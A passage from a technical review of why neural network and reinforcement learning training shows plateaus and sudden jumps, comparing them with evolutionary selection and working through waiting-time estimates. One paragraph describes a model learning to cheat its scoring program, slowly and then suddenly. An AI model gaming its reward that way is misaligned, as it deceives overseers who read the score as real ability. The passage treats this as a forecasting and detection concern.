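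- **Differences between units, set by the starting weights.** In networks where a unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights, growth roughly follows dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 at time 999. One that starts at 0.0008 is then still at 0.004, so a small initial lead becomes a 250-fold one.

The researchers tested predictions that distinguish these cases. Adding units hardly changed the plateaus of linear networks, but it shortened those of simplified attention networks, because the gaps between the leading units are smaller when more units are randomly initialized. When all the patterns in the data were equally strong, linear networks lost every plateau except the first, while attention networks kept theirs in shorter form. Plateau length can therefore depend on the network's width, the data and the starting weights, all of which a developer knows or can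 measure.

The theory also predicts when stages are absent. Large random starting weights are far from the invariant manifolds, and plateaus become shorter and less distinct as the starting scale increases. Stages also disappear if a single unit can solve the whole task. Networks with tanh units, whose response flattens for large inputs, usually lack clear stages too. They begin like linear networks, but once their weights are large, the pattern they have formed no longer keeps them near a smaller network's solution.

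### A race between dormant neurons

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this picture into a procedure that predicts when each drop occurs. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny. Training alternates between two phases.

1. During a plateau, the active neurons have done what they can. Each dormant neuron separately turns toward directions that would reduce the remaining error, and grows at a rate that depends on how useful its current direction is.
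2. The first dormant neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together, which produces the drop in loss and changes the remaining error for the next round.

The loss drops when a neuron's usefulness, added up over time, reaches a threshold that depends on the neuron's starting size. If growth is proportional to current size, the threshold is the natural logarithm of one over the starting size, or 6.9 for a start of 0.001. If growth is proportional to the square of the size, the threshold for the same start is 999. Because these thresholds depend on the starting weights, the length of the plateau is in principle predictable from the first step.

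Kunin and colleagues applied the method to modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their networks learned the component waves of the number encoding one at a time, from largest to smallest. In one run with 18 neurons, the waves had amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the predicted curves closely matched actual training. The estimated minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its amplitude, so halving the amplitude makes the wait eight times as long if the dormant neurons are the same size.

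Neurons are only partly independent in this model. Dormant neurons do not affect one another, but each activation changes the remaining error and therefore what the other neurons can usefully learn. The result of the order test is also mixed, because neurons activate one at a time but several may be growing during the same plateau.

The theory is mathematically connected to the population model. Kunin and colleagues motivate the theory with a 2011 theorem by Yuri Bakhtin, who later co-wrote *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*. The theorem describes a system that starts at a resting point and receives vanishingly small random disturbances. On a suitably compressed time scale, the system's path becomes a series of standstills at resting points, with instantaneous jumps between them. The plateaus and jumps common to both models thus reflect a general property of movement between saddle points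 and do not require mutations.

### Learning while the loss is flat

A network can even find all the right features while its loss has barely changed. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) proves this for a student network trained to imitate a teacher network. The teacher's output depends on only a few of the many directions in the input, and the student has to learn which ones. By a certain step, the directions that most affect the student's output are exactly the teacher's, but the loss is still within 1 percent of its starting value and falls substantially only later. If the plateau is long enough relative to the size of the starting weights, the student finds the directions within about the first tenth of it.

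The loss drops only some time after the student has found the right features, because its output weights are fixed at very small values. The features therefore have almost no effect on the output until the hidden weights have become large. With smaller output weights, the loss drops later, but the student finds the features just as early.

Kumar also tested a measure that does not require knowing the teacher. It keeps only the input directions the student already relies on most, then refits the output weights. In the six clearest cases with a common type of neuron, the ordinary training loss during the plateau was about 5 to 11 times the refitted loss. A developer who computed only the ordinary loss would have missed most of what these networks had learned.

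The theorem applies to an infinitely wide network and an idealized version of Muon, a recent training method. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, this version takes steps of a fixed length even when the gradient is small. In Kumar's deeper networks, the approximation used in practical Muon disrupted the pattern of continued learning while the loss stayed flat. It is unknown whether the refitting measure would give useful warnings in large training runs.

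### How much jump times should vary between seeds

The timing test needs a prediction for how jump times vary when only the seed changes. The following estimate is not taken from any of the works above, but it uses their growth laws. Suppose that a quantity x grows near a saddle as dx/dt = λx, where λ is the growth rate, and that the jump occurs when x reaches 1 in size. Let the starting value be εZ, where ε is a small number and Z is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The wait is

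T = (1/λ)·[ln(1/ε) − ln|Z|].

The quantity ln|Z| has a mean of −0.64 and a standard deviation of 1.11. The average wait is therefore (ln(1/ε) + 0.64)/λ, with a standard deviation of 1.11/λ. With ε = 0.001, the coefficient of variation is 0.15, far below the value of 1 for a memoryless wait. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but leave the standard deviation unchanged, so the coefficient falls to 0.08 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

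For an average wait of 10,000 steps and ε = 0.001, a central 95 percent forecast made at the start runs from about 8,100 to 13,700 steps, a far narrower range than for a memoryless wait. Measuring x during the plateau would improve the forecast, because the remaining wait is ln(1/x)/λ. If the measured x were off by a factor of two, the prediction would shift by 0.69/λ, less than a tenth of the average wait.

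Plateau length could vary even less in real networks. In a linear network with 100 hidden units, all the units contribute to the same growing feature and their random starting values largely average out, so the standard deviation drops from 1.11/λ to about 0.07/λ. Small random errors in the gradient during the plateau have much the same effect as a slightly larger ε, because the earliest errors have the most time to grow.

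Waiting times are spread very differently at flatter saddles. If dx/dt = λx², the wait from a small positive start x₀ is approximately 1/(λx₀), so halving x₀ doubles the wait, whereas under exponential growth it adds only a fixed amount. Gaussian starts are close enough to zero, often enough, that the average wait is infinite. The table compares the possibilities, with ε = 0.001 for the exponential case and positive starts for the flatter saddle.

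| Process | Coefficient of variation | Central 95 percent range, in multiples of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless wait | 1 | 0.04 to 5.3 |
| Exponential growth, dx/dt = λx | 0.15 | 0.84 to 1.4 |
| Flatter saddle, dx/dt = λx², one unit | no finite value | 0.30 to 22 |
| Flatter saddle, first of 100 units | about 0.14 | 0.74 to 1.3 |

A wide spread in waiting times across seeds is therefore not enough to establish SSWM, because a flat saddle could easily give a coefficient of variation near 1 in a handful of runs without any rare event. However, waiting times at a flat saddle are not memoryless, because once a run has waited far longer than usual, the median remaining wait is about as long as the time already spent.

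The last row shows why width matters. If any one of 100 units can end the plateau, the unit with the largest starting value does so, and the largest of 100 random numbers varies much less than a single one. The long tail should therefore appear mainly when few units can end the plateau or when all of them have to overcome the same obstacle.

Flat saddles also give less warning. Under exponential growth from 0.001, x has grown about thirtyfold halfway through the plateau. With dx/dt = λx², it has only doubled by the halfway point and takes 90 percent of the plateau to reach ten times its starting value. A plot of this hidden quantity would still look much like a plateau, although precise measurements of x and λ would be enough to predict the jump.

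Depth can make a saddle flatter. In a linear network with three layers of weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, so when all three start equal, each weight x follows dx/dt = λx². *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) describes this effect more generally, with more derivatives of the loss vanishing along the escape path as layers are added. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the result to networks with smooth nonlinear units. In those networks, the flatness depends on how many layers have weights small enough to suppress the signal, so a deep network need not have a very flat saddle if most of its layers start at a normal scale.

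Simulations of a simpler network support the logarithmic formula. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two neurons that start nearly symmetric and must separate before the loss can fall. The time to separate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of input dimensions, while the later descent took nearly constant time. Each data point is an average over only five seeds, too few to measure the shape of the distribution across seeds.

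### Features that need several parts at once

In some tasks, the starting signal is extremely weak. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analyzed a learner that must find one unknown direction in an N-dimensional space, using a fresh example at each step. The overlap m between the learner's guess and the correct direction is about 1/√N for a random guess. While m is small, its average growth rate is proportional to m^(k−1), where k is the task's information exponent. An exponent of 2 gives exponential growth, and an exponent of 3 gives the flatter saddle described above.

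The number of examples needed to leave the plateau scales as N for k = 1, as N·ln N for k = 2, and as N^(k−1) for larger k, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. For N = 3,000, this gives 3,000 for k = 1, about 24,000 for k = 2, and 9 million for k = 3. Small changes to a task can change k, which is 1 if the learner has to fit the function x³ but 3 if it has to fit x³ − 3x. Someone who did not know k could misjudge the plateau's length by a factor of thousands.

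Ben Arous and colleagues call the plateau a search phase and the drop a descent phase. For exponents of 2 or more, the search phase uses almost all the data. In their simulations, four runs on the same task took visibly different paths through the search phase when started at random, while runs that began at an overlap of 0.5 stayed close to one predictable curve. Sweeps in the model of Bakhtin and colleagues similarly have a random start and then a predictable course.

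Gradient descent most resembles SSWM during the search, when the random error in each step is larger than the average improvement, so progress is visible only over many steps. A plot of m would be noisy and almost flat for a long time. But each example still contributes a faint signal that points the right way on average, whereas a population waiting for a mutation has no such signal to accumulate.

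Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the analysis to tasks that networks learn in several stages. In their main example, each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the answer depends on only a few of them. The network does not know which ones. If the answer is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄, no smaller group of inputs provides any information about it, so the network has to identify all four together. Suppose the target is instead

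z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The network can now learn z₁ first, use it to find z₂, and so on. Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a task as the largest number of new inputs the network must identify at once when it learns the terms in the best order. The leap is 4 for the single product and 1 for the sum. They conjecture that training takes about d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least 2, and about d steps for a leap of 1. With d = 100, that is roughly a million steps for the single product and 100 for the sum, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

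In a simulation with d = 100 and 300 neurons, the target required leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in successive drops, and the plateaus were consistent with about d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. Learning one part changed how long the next would take, so these jumps fail the independence test in the same way as the citrate mutations. The length of the previous plateau would be a poor guide to the next, and a forecaster would need to know which prerequisites a skill has and which of them the network has already learned.

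Large leaps also reduce the advantage of gradient descent over blind search. A blind search for the right four inputs among 100 has about 3.9 million combinations to try. Gradient descent needs around a million steps, and each step uses all 100 inputs. The total work for both methods grows as the fourth power of the number of inputs, d. Wilke's simulated populations were similarly sensitive to the number of changes needed at once.

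The two kinds of search still produce different waits. A blind search that tries random combinations learns nothing from its failures, so its wait is memoryless. Gradient descent gradually builds weight on the relevant inputs, but Abbe and colleagues prove that for a single product this progress is hard to detect until late in the plateau. If training stops too early, no choice of output weights lets a network of modest width approximate the answer from its hidden layer. Kumar's refitting measure would give no early warning in that case.

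### How far the theory reaches

Most of these results apply to simplified networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and invariant manifolds exist in deep networks, but they analyze movement between them only in two-layer networks. For deeper networks they use simulations, many of which also show stages. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their procedure matches gradient flow covers only an especially simple kind of linear network, as the starting weights approach zero. The proof by Abbe and colleagues covers a narrower class of tasks than their conjecture and applies to training the two layers one after the other, although their simulation trained both together.

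Gradient flow also leaves out the effects of finite steps and noise. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) constructs a loss function on which plain gradient descent takes several times longer to escape each successive saddle point than the one before. Adding small random disturbances makes the escape times about equal. Noise can therefore shorten plateaus and change their relative lengths, even though the network does not need a rare favorable disturbance to make progress.

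Some plateaus may have little to do with saddles. In *Plateau Phenomenon in Gradient Descent Training of ReLU networks*, Ainsworth and Shin (2020) studied neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold. They found that plateaus correspond to periods when the number of training examples activating each neuron stays constant. Fast progress can resume when a neuron begins to respond to different examples. A forecaster would then need to measure how close neurons are to their thresholds, because the strength of a growing feature might not help predict when the plateau will end.

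Practical training often starts from larger weights than the theory assumes, and Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves do not always look stepwise. They suggest that many small transitions could add up to a smooth curve. If so, a model could learn individual features abruptly while its loss falls smoothly, and forecasters would have to look for plateaus and jumps in specific skills.

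## Training that waits for a rare success: reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

On most of the plateaus described so far, gradient descent had some signal to follow, even if it was too faint to affect the loss. Reinforcement learning can remove that signal completely. A model attempts a task, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, a model that keeps failing gets the same reward whatever it tries, so it has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance. Gradient training comes closest here to waiting for a mutation.

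### The wait for the first success

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model.

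The table shows how long a model that succeeds once in a million attempts has to wait.

| Attempts per update | Average successes per update | Chance of at least one | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 1 percent | 100 updates |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 63 percent | 1.6 updates |
| 10⁷ | 10 | 99.995 percent | 1 update |

The first success takes a million attempts on average in every row, but larger batches fit those attempts into fewer updates. With 10,000 attempts per update, the wait is memoryless and its coefficient of variation is almost exactly 1, while with ten million there is almost no wait. The number of attempts per update corresponds to the population size N, and the success probability corresponds to the beneficial mutation rate U_b. Unlike a wild population, a training run can leave the SSWM regime if its developer pays for more attempts. At a success probability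 of 10⁻¹², however, even ten million attempts per update leave an average wait of 100,000 updates.

The wait is memoryless only while the probability of success stays constant. Developers usually train on many problems at once, and progress on the easier ones can change the probability of solving a hard one, much as earlier mutations changed the probability of evolving citrate use in Lenski's bacteria.

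### From one success to many

Most new beneficial mutants die out by chance. A success in training is less easily lost, because the update changes the model's parameters and the change lasts unless later updates undo it. But one success may change the model only a little. Suppose each success raises the log-odds of succeeding again by δ (the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). While successes are rare, each one then shortens the next wait by a factor of e^δ. In the example with 10,000 attempts per update, the total wait averages 100/(1 − e^(−δ)) updates, with a coefficient of variation of √tanh(δ/2).

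| Rise in log-odds per success (δ) | Average total wait | Coefficient of variation | Successes before the rate reaches one per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 updates | 0.99 | about 1 |
| 1 | 158 updates | 0.68 | about 5 |
| 0.1 | 1,051 updates | 0.22 | about 46 |

Only the first row resembles SSWM. In the last row, the score looks flat for about a thousand updates, but a count of individual successes would show them becoming more frequent well before the jump. A pass-or-fail reward therefore does not guarantee an unpredictable jump. Predictability depends on how much a single success changes the model, which the developer partly controls through the learning rate.

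Once successes are frequent, chance averages out and their share p follows a smooth curve. Biologists describe selection among competing types with the replicator equation. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes it in a convenient form: the logarithm of each type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. If reward takes the place of fitness and a success earns Δ more than a failure, a success exceeds the average by Δ(1 − p). The share of successes then obeys

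dp/dt = Δ·p(1 − p).

This is the sweep equation, with Δ in place of the selection coefficient. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the connection to a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin, who showed that a simple learning rule approaches the replicator equation as its steps become very small. The natural policy gradient also produces this equation. It measures a step's size by how much the model's choices change, whereas ordinary gradient descent measures it by how much the parameters change.

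Ordinary gradient descent is much slower when successes are rare. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analyzed a small softmax model, which has one adjustable score per action and converts the scores into probabilities. Each score changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage (here, its reward minus the average) times the probability of trying it. With only two actions, success and failure, the two scores move apart at a rate of 2Δ·p(1 − p), which gives

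dp/dt = 2Δ·p²(1 − p)².

The extra factor of p appears because the model rarely tries a rare behavior and so rarely reinforces it. GRPO lies between these two cases. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch raises a behavior's log-weight in proportion to its share of attempts times its average advantage. For a pass-or-fail reward and very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns this update into dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2), up to a constant factor.

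The table gives the time needed to reach a 50 percent success rate under each equation when Δ is 1. Time units differ between methods, so the times are best compared down each column.

| Starting success rate | Natural policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | Ordinary softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 1 percent | 4.6 | 9.8 | 54 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

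Under the ordinary gradient, a model that starts with a success rate of one in a million spends 99.9 percent of this time below 0.1 percent. The curve has the same shape as escape from a flat saddle. Groups of 16 are too small for GRPO's full benefit because they limit a lone success to an advantage of 3.9. When successes are much rarer than one in 16, growth again follows the slow law, but about four times as fast as under the ordinary gradient.

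The choice of equation strongly affects forecasts. If a forecaster overestimates the starting success rate a hundredfold, the natural policy gradient will take 4.6 time units longer than predicted, but the ordinary gradient will take about a hundred times as long as predicted.

Language models add a complication because all their behaviors share the same parameters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy, replicator-like equation for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. In this equation, a solution's fitness includes the effects of updates on other solutions and other prompts. One success can therefore make success more likely on many problems at once, whereas a beneficial mutation in one bacterium does not help its competitors.

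### A delayed jump in a language model

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, deliberately created such a delayed jump. They used puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which a player designs a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions during its earlier training. In one family, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given pattern of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

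Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Giving partial credit for each test case a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01 percent. Partial credit was then used only as a warm-up before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

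The flat plot alone can't establish whether the model went those 450 steps without a success. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 prompts, or 768 in total, so the plateau contained about 346,000 attempts. A single memoryless wait of that length for a first success would imply a success rate of about three in a million. A rate of 0.1 percent would also look flat on the plot, but it would produce at least one success in about 54 percent of the steps.

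An experiment with replay favors the second picture. Sun and colleagues saved successful attempts and reused up to three of them in training when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, although the model then took longer to reach its final level. Replay can help only if successes already exist, so they were probably becoming more common slowly during at least part of the plateau. Counting them could have given some warning of the jump.

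The same group's experiments with bouncing-ball simulations support this conclusion. The model could already solve some of the basic problems before training, and the team used a pass-or-fail reward from the start. Performance still stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70 percent around step 200. The curve looked much the same even though training didn't have to wait for a first success.

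The Manufactoria jumps also depended on what the model had learned before. Sun and colleagues first trained it on one of two other puzzle families of similar difficulty. The model nearly mastered the target puzzles after practicing with repeating color patterns, but not after practicing with colors as binary numbers. Partial credit did not always help. On a harder family, the partial score rose a little and leveled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Early in training, a forecaster might have had trouble telling this plateau from one that was about to end.

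These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that untrained models often match trained ones when allowed enough attempts, which suggests that training amplifies standing variation. Sun and colleagues offer their puzzles as a counterexample. But if the 128 attempts covered each of the 100 test puzzles, the untrained model failed 12,800 times, which rules out only an average success rate above about 0.02 percent. At 768 attempts per step, a true rate of one in ten thousand would produce a success about every 13 steps, while a rate of one in a billion would produce one about every 1.3 million steps. Either rate could lie behind a score of zero on an ordinary test, so such a score is very little help in predicting how long the wait will be.

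### Plateaus and steady progress when successes are common

Reinforcement learning can produce plateaus even when successes are frequent. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere on the grid in the others. The network usually began by moving up or left at random. After a long plateau, it switched to heading for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. After another plateau, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was.

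Moving up and left at random eventually reaches the corner, so the network already succeeded often during the first plateau but lacked a better strategy. Elliott and colleagues ran 12 combinations of settings with 14 or 15 seeds each. The networks adopted the first strategy consistently early, while the timing of the second depended strongly on how much the reward fell with delay. In two combinations, every network skipped the corner strategy and went directly from the first to the last. In a third, only some networks did, so chance affected the path as well as the timing.

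The researchers explain the stages by a trade-off between performance and complexity. Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs all possible parameter values by how well they fit the data so far. It prefers a simple strategy at first and switches to a better but more complex one after n episodes, where

n/ln n = (difference in complexity)/(difference in average reward).

Their complexity estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. Given the difference of 98 between the first two, the idealized learner would make the first switch after about 114,000 episodes if the better strategy earned 0.01 more reward per episode, or after about 53,000 if it earned 0.02 more. The switch depends on the amount of data and does not require a rare event. Elliott and colleagues note that exactly how this learner relates to gradient descent is still unknown, so we cannot yet use the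 formula to predict when a jump will occur in a real training run.

In other cases, progress is close to a straight line. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. For each weight matrix, the team isolated the largest single component of the change since the start of training. These components alone reproduced about 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning scores. They also changed almost linearly during training, with an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. The team could predict their later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5 percent.

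This made it possible to skip part of the training by extrapolating the weights. In one GRPO run, the average score on six tests was 45.3 after 40 percent of the steps. Extrapolating from that point raised it to 49.4, close to the 51.5 from full training. Extrapolating after 10 percent of the steps gave only 43.4.

This is good evidence against a universal pattern of waits and jumps, but it comes from models that already succeeded often. After 10 percent of that run, the model solved 65 percent of the problems on one mathematics test and 85 percent on another. Even a perfect sweep looks linear between 20 and 80 percent, where the logistic curve stays within about two percentage points of a straight line. The forecasting method also relates changes in the weights to changes in accuracy, so it has nothing to fit if accuracy is zero at every checkpoint. Early extrapolation is therefore likely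 to fail on the problems most prone to sudden jumps.

### Which behaviors spread

Several groups now use ideas from population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior. The *Beam Model Technical Report* starts from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning, when the model has learned only to imitate text and example answers. A behavior's frequency at this point helps predict its frequency at the end of training, but frequencies can change greatly in between. The predictions improved when the developers also measured each behavior's advantage under the reward. They compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs. This approach treats behaviors as standing variation, meaning variants that are already present, so it cannot predict when a behavior too rare to measure will first appear.

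Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training setups. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, uses replicator-like equations to study when models will learn to reason explicitly about how to get reward. In its simulations, more varied training favors this general strategy over tricks that work on a single task, even if the strategy starts out rare. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them.

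Geodesic's small model shows an important difference from biological selection. Two types with equal fitness keep the same ratio under the replicator equation, but under the ordinary softmax gradient, the more common of two equally rewarded actions becomes even more common because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more. In many simulated runs that Geodesic started with the two actions equally likely, chance differences in the first few samples led to different outcomes. Larger batches and smaller steps made the outcomes vary less.

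A real language model showed a similar divergence. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model on rewards it gave its own answers. All 60 runs began with the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, but they ended up with very different personalities, including one that professed love for the universe and one that praised its own answers as complete and well structured. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and self-assigned rewards probably leave far more room for such differences than a mathematics test would. The result is about which behavior spreads, so it is not evidence that the timing of jumps is memoryless.

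Geodesic's model also suggests how a harmful behavior could appear late. In one example, an honest method earns an average reward of 0.8 because the model being trained can solve only 80 percent of the problems. A method that cheats the scoring program always earns 1. If the honest method is common enough at the start, the trained model learns it first. Suppose cheating then makes up 0.1 percent of attempts. By the softmax equation, cheating needs about 2,500 time units to reach half of all attempts, while the honest method needs only about 8 to rise from 10 to 50 percent. The score would stay near 0.8 for a long time and then rise to 1. Someone watching only the score could mistake the slow growth of cheating for a sudden gain in ability.

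### Small mutations and rare mutations

Researchers can also train networks by mutation and selection, without calculating a gradient. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* analyzes a simple version. In each trial, the algorithm adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter and keeps the change only if the loss does not rise. For very small σ, the parameters move down the gradient by about 0.4σ per trial on average. Each parameter also receives random noise of about 0.7σ. In a network with a million parameters, the combined noise is about 1,800 times as large as the movement down the gradient. The noise cancels when averaged over many runs, leaving a form of gradient descent. In the paper's simulations, the match also holds approximately for mutations of finite size.

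This result concerns the size of mutations, whereas SSWM depends on how often beneficial ones arise, so it doesn't show that SSWM and gradient descent are the same process. The difference can be calculated for a network with a million parameters on a slope of steepness 1, where the loss curves upward with curvature 1 in every direction. A random change helps only if moving down the slope lowers the loss by more than moving in all the other directions raises it. That increase grows with the square of σ.

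| Size of the random change (σ) | Share of changes that lower the loss |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 48 percent |
| 10⁻⁶ | 31 percent |
| 10⁻⁵ | about one in 3.5 million |

Each row uses the same number of trials. When changes are tiny, improvements are so common that the loss falls steadily, but when changes are a hundred times larger, the search takes millions of trials to find each improvement and the loss falls in steps. Ronald Fisher made a similar geometric argument about organisms in 1930. The assumption of few mutations that Kucharavy and colleagues adopt limits how often mutations occur but not how large they are. Predicting whether a search will produce steps requires knowing both.

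Even when improvements are common, good ones can be rare. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. With only 100 parameters, about one direction in 20 million comes within 60 degrees of it. A blind search therefore needs a very large number of trials to match a single gradient step.

Near a saddle point, making mutations smaller no longer makes them more likely to lower the loss. When the gradient is exactly zero, with one downhill direction and nine equally curved uphill ones, about 1.5 percent of random changes lower the loss, whatever their size. With 99 uphill directions, the share is far below one in a trillion. A mutation-based search there would have to wait for a rare event, whereas gradient descent needs only a slight displacement along the downhill direction, which later steps enlarge.

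### Escape over a barrier

Random noise in training could also create memoryless waits. If a network sits in a valley of the loss landscape and a better valley lies beyond a ridge, gradient descent without noise would never leave the first valley. With noise, a lucky series of steps can carry the network over the ridge. After each failed attempt, the network slides back with no lasting trace of the failure, so the wait is almost memoryless.

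*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* also covers a search that can cross ridges because it sometimes accepts changes that raise the loss. It accepts an increase of ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), so a smaller β means it accepts bad changes more often. Kramers' law, a standard result in physics, implies that the average wait at a ridge of height H grows roughly as e^(βH). If βH is 5, the wait is about 150 times the basic time scale of movement in the valley. At 10 it is about 22,000 times, and at 20 about 485 million times.

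This steep growth is one reason to doubt that barriers explain many jumps. Only barriers within a narrow range of heights produce a long plateau that ends before training does, because lower ones cause hardly any delay and higher ones take longer to cross than any training run lasts. Large networks also have many directions in which to go around a barrier. A point is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction, and Kucharavy and colleagues cite work suggesting that extra parameters connect good solutions and help gradient descent avoid getting trapped. Still, a large network might face so many barriers that a few fall in the right range.

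Developers could test which of the three explanations fits a particular jump by changing the batch size, which is easy to do. Larger batches reduce the noise in gradient descent. If the jump required crossing a ridge, doubling the batch size would roughly double the exponent βH in Kramers' law, so a wait of 150 time units could become one of 22,000. If the jump came from the growth of a small feature, less noise would change the wait only modestly. In reinforcement learning, a larger batch would shorten the wait for a rare success. The ridge-crossing estimate is approximate because real gradient noise varies across the landscape and would not follow Kramers' law exactly.

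### Language models that mutate programs

Some AI systems use mutation and selection literally. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the system stores promising programs as starting points for further changes. The programs can improve without changing the language model's parameters.

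In the simplest search of this type, the system keeps only the best program found so far. If one proposal in 10,000 improves on it and the system tests 1,000 proposals a day, the expected wait for an improvement is ten days, no matter how long the system has already waited. Such a search fits SSWM even better than most bacteria do. When the test is exact, chance cannot eliminate an improvement, and the new program replaces the old one immediately, so there is no sweep to observe. The best score would stay flat between sudden jumps, and counting rare successes would give no warning of the next jump.

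Practical systems depart from this picture in ways that generally make progress faster. A language model can use earlier programs and their scores to choose its next change, and it can change several parts of a program at once. If an improvement needed three specific edits, each with a one in a thousand chance, independent random edits would produce all three together about once in a billion tries. A language model that has learned how such edits work together might propose all three within a few hundred tries. Keeping many different programs also preserves standing variation, which can help because a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

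The chance of success also changes as the search proceeds. An improvement can open up new possibilities or use up one of the last easy gains, which may help explain why Yin and Wang found that tasks that had already involved a long wait tended to have a long wait ahead. For program search, a forecaster can estimate the current success rate from the number of proposals and improvements so far, then calculate the chance of at least one more improvement within a given budget. At one success in 10,000 proposals, that chance is 63 percent with a budget of 10,000 proposals and 95 percent with 30,000. Those odds hold only while the program and the language model stay the same. A better language model could suddenly raise the success rate by an amount that can't be predicted from the earlier waits.

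## Experiments on small networks: changes during a plateau and the spread of jump times

Small networks take little compute to train and are simple enough to inspect at every step. Researchers can therefore look for hidden growth during a plateau (the arrival test) and retrain a network hundreds of times to measure how much the jump time varies between seeds (the timing test). Most of these experiments use arithmetic or logic puzzles with a known solution, so researchers know what to look for inside the network.

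### Grokking and the first hidden progress measures

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing examples to answering new ones correctly. They trained networks on modular arithmetic and held back some of the possible sums for testing. The plateau is in test accuracy, the share of held-back sums answered correctly, because the training loss is already low.

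Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, usually drives the later change. Once a network has memorized its examples, the gradient of the loss is small, but weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters. In modular arithmetic, the general rule works with smaller parameters than a memorized table does.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out that a network adds numbers after grokking by representing them as waves of a few frequencies and combining the waves with trigonometry. This let them split the network's output into a part that follows the rule and a remainder. Their "restricted loss" keeps only the rule-following part, so it falls when that part begins to give good answers to new examples. Their "excluded loss" removes that part and measures how well the remainder fits the training examples.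 They divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The rule-following part grew during circuit formation, while test accuracy was still flat. It jumped during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized remainder.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of k particular bits, out of n, are 1. This is the same kind of problem as the single product that Abbe and colleagues analyzed. Small networks learned it abruptly, after a number of steps that grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. A blind search for the right bits would scale in the same way, so the length of the plateau could not be used to distinguish blind search from gradual progress. The paper's mathematical analysis ruled out a process in which gradient descent "stumbles in the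 dark", and showed that training gradually amplifies the correct solution without a visible effect on loss or error.

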